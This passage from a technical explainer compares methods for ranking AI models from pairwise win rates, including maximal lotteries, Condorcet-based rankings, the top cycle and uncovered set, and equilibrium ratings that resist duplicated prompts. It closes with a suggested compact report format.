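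Voting also discards the size of each win. A model that 51 percent of voters prefer to every rival gets a probability of 1, even if the other 49 percent find it useless. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximal lotteries can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. It proposes robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over plausible changes in the mix of preferences. On large preference datasets, robust lotteries gave more reliable win rates across annotators and a stable set of top models.

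Pooling users' preferences into one win-rate table loses information before any ranking is computed. Suppose half of all users rank four models a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, c, b, a. Each model then wins half its comparisons against every other model. The table is the same if half the users rank them b, a, d, c and the other half c, d, a, b. Yet offering only a and d would give every user their favourite in the first population and no user their favourite in the second. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) uses a similar pair of populations, with identical Bradley-Terry rankings, to argue that leaderboards should represent differing preferences fairly.

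One remedy is to evaluate agents separately for different kinds of prompts or users. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates an equilibrium that depends on the context. In simulations with intransitive preferences, its estimates were closer to the true result for each context than those from Bradley-Terry models that also took context into account.

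### A list with the Condorcet winner first

Soft Condorcet Optimization returns a complete ranking by minimizing a smoothed count of the votes that the ranking contradicts. If there is a Condorcet winner, it comes first when this count is at its true minimum.

Without the smoothing, the method would be the Kemeny rule. On 865 sets of ballots with at most ten candidates, the method's order differed from Kemeny's on at most 4.3 percent of pairs, on average, in each size group. Lanctot and colleagues also tried another loss function that has no misleading local minima, but using it removes the guarantee for Condorcet winners.

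The method has to break a cycle somewhere to produce a ranking. In the four-agent example, the orders A-B-C-D, B-C-A-D and C-A-B-D are equally good. Which one the method returns can depend on the starting ratings or the random order of the votes. The published list would not show that the other two exist. An evaluator can detect these alternatives by running the method several times.

The ratings don't estimate win rates, so the method is most useful to someone who needs a complete list and cares more about the order than predicted margins.

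### A group of leaders

The top cycle and the uncovered set are two ways to choose a group of leaders when no agent beats all the others. Both use only the favourites in each pair:

- The top cycle contains every agent that can reach all the others through a chain of wins.
- The uncovered set leaves out an agent if some other agent beats it and also beats everyone it beats.

If there is a Condorcet winner, both sets contain only that agent. In the four-agent example, both are A, B and C.

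The top cycle and the uncovered set can also differ greatly. In the earlier table, ten agents are in perfect order except that the last beats the first. Agent 1 beats agent 2, which beats agent 3, and so on down to agent 10, which beats agent 1, so the top cycle contains all ten. The uncovered set contains only agents 1, 2 and 10. Agents 3 to 9 are excluded because agent 2 beats each of them and every agent that each of them beats.

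The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle (*Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, 2026). The top cycle can include an option that every voter considers worse than some other option, which *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) describes as its main drawback.

Both sets can change when a close result flips, and a missing result can leave them undetermined. If A beats B, B beats C, and A and C have never met, the leading group is either A alone or all three. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (Alqithami, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no record of whether one agent beats another with a smooth function of the win rate. Each agent then gets a membership score between 0 and 1, and a neural network can learn to predict the sets from noisy records.

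Alqithami trained networks on simulated tables with 12 agents and tested them on larger ones, including tables with planted cycles. In one test with 24 agents, the true uncovered set contained several agents but not all. The new method had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for networks that predicted membership directly, where 1 means the predicted set matches the true set exactly and 0 means they don't overlap. But it found the exact set only 1.2 percent of the time. With 48 agents, it selected 26 on average when the true set had 13.

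These gains came from a version that used the smooth scores for training and the original yes-or-no rule for the final choice. Choosing the set from the smooth scores showed no advantage at equal computing time. The scores are also hard to interpret. If every pair of agents is evenly matched, each agent scores 0.625 for the uncovered set, which could look like evidence that it belongs there. For the top cycle, the scores stayed much more accurate on planted cycles than on tables with long chains of wins, where the average error reached 0.85 with 96 agents.

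A simpler method draws many plausible tables from the observed counts, finds the uncovered set in each, and reports how often each agent belongs to it. Alqithami tested this method and the smooth scores on 12 sets of rankings from elections and sports, using a quarter of the records to reconstruct the set found from all of them. The simpler method did better, with an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.65. It also expresses uncertainty in terms readers can understand, such as "in the leading group in 80 percent of plausible tables".

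### Ratings that ignore repeated prompts

When anyone can submit prompts to a website, people can repeat a prompt as often as they like. Liu and colleagues, who ran the duplicated-prompt experiment described earlier, therefore made the choice of prompts part of the game. Two players, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model and want its answer to win. A third player picks the prompt and scores higher when it separates the two models. The rebel is penalized for picking the same model as the king, so it has to look for the best challenger.

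A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching from the equilibrium strategy to that model. At an exact equilibrium, no rating is positive, and the best models score 0.

Games with three players can have many equilibria. Picking the one with the most entropy would again let copies of an option change the result. If a player has two options, A and B, the most even mix gives each of them half, but if someone adds nine copies of B, it gives B and its copies ten elevenths. Liu and colleagues use a version of entropy that accounts for how similarly two options perform and treats identical ones as one option.

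With this correction, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar at first, with a few models moving by one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added 500 redundant prompts chosen to hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stayed first in the equilibrium ranking but fell in the Elo ranking. This stability isn't guaranteed when the added prompts are near copies, although the rankings changed only gradually when they tested this. In their simulation of model development, selecting models by equilibrium ratings also kept the models' skills varied, while selecting by Elo did not.

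*Deviation Ratings* avoids choosing a single equilibrium. It allows the players' choices to be correlated, so an equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of choices. In equilibrium, no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed option beforehand. A model's rating is again the average gain from switching to it. The algorithm makes the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings that reach this limit, and repeats for the rest. Each step is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

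The resulting ratings are unique, and adding exact copies of models or prompts doesn't change them. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings equal Nash averages up to a constant. In the four-agent example, they are again 0, 0, 0 and -2.

*Deviation Ratings* applies the method to LiveBench, which scores language models on 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each with strengths on different tasks. This tie isn't evidence of a cycle, because the game compares models by the difference between their scores, so each task on its own has a consistent order. The paper argues that such specialists belong together unless the evaluator makes further assumptions about which tasks matter.

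Lanctot and colleagues reject the idea that repeated tasks should never count, because the evaluator would lose control over the weights. Liu and colleagues reply that protecting only against copied models is not enough on an open platform. The right choice depends on why the prompts repeat. If half of all users ask for help with code, the repetition reflects what people need, and ignoring it would make the ranking less useful to them. Repetition is not evidence of such a need when one developer submits the same prompt 500 times. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from a table of results and needs information about who submitted the prompts.

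### What an upset does to each method

The methods often agree on simple tables. A single upset brings out their differences. In the ten-agent table below, every favourite wins 73 percent of the time:

| | A, B and C in a cycle, all beat D | Ten in order, but 10 beats 1 | 0.55/0.95 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | A, B, C tie; then D | 1, 2 tie; 3 to 8 in order; 9, 10 tie | 2, 1, 3 |
| Nash averaging | A, B, C tie; then D | 1, 2, 10 tie; 3 to 9 tie | 1; then 2, 3 tie |
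| Repeated maximal lotteries | A, B, C; then D | 1, 2, 10; then 3 to 9 in order | 1, 2, 3 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | one of three orders; then D | 1 to 10 in order | 1, 2, 3 |
| Top cycle | A, B, C | all ten | 1 |
| Uncovered set | A, B, C | 1, 2, 10 | 1 |

Nash averaging puts agent 10 in joint first place, although agent 10 loses to eight of its nine opponents. It also gives agents 3 to 9 the same score, even though their results against one another put them in a consistent order. Ratings, or voting methods that produce a full order, are better for comparing those seven.

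Agent 10's high place makes sense in a contest where opponents can adapt, because agent 10 would be the best reply if everyone chose agent 1. Someone choosing a language model for office work faces no such opponent, and doing well on the work matters more than beating one strong model. Nash averaging takes an adversarial view, and Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call Nash "a harsh master". This view therefore suits game-playing programs and security tests better than general recommendations.

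When a user needs to choose one agent, the best way to choose also depends on whether they face an opponent. In the four-agent example, choosing A, B or C at random ensures that no opponent beats the user on average, while always choosing A lets an opponent pick C and win 73 percent of the time. Without an opponent, the user has no reason to randomise and can choose among the three by price, speed or results on the tasks they care about. The three-way tie is still useful because it rules out D.

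An equilibrium score is easier to explain if the evaluator breaks it down by opponent or task. D's score of -2, for example, is the sum of -2/3 from each of A, B and C. Liu and colleagues and *Deviation Ratings* both publish such breakdowns. A breakdown can also show that one task has most of the weight, as web shopping did on AgentBench.

Game Arena uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, and the choice of which role to test, such as werewolf or villager, is part of the game that defines the rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduce the rating's sensitivity to noise in two ways. They use a correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium might put all its weight on one role and magnify the noise in that role's results. They also replace differences in win rates with the probability that one model is really better than the other in a role, which is close to one half when the data are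 unclear.

Elo would have been enough to give the overall order of the eight models, since the Werewolf table has no cycles. The equilibrium rating also shows which roles each model is good or bad at.

### A short report

None of these methods can replace the table itself, since each discards results that another reader may need. The win rates and game counts let readers apply whichever method suits their purpose. Here is what a compact report could contain, using the four-agent example and assuming 100 games per pair:

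| What to report | Four-agent example |
|---|---|
| Full table, with the number of games for each pair | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 73% of the time; each beats D 88%; 100 games per pair |
| Ratings, with 95% intervals | A, B and C: 0.5 ± 0.2; D: -1.5 ± 0.3 |
| Cyclic share and noise floor, in log-odds | 20%; noise alone would give about 2% |
| Strongest cycles | A, B, C: curl 3.0 ± 0.8 |
| Loss from using one number | 0.055 extra log loss per new game; largest error 23 percentage points |
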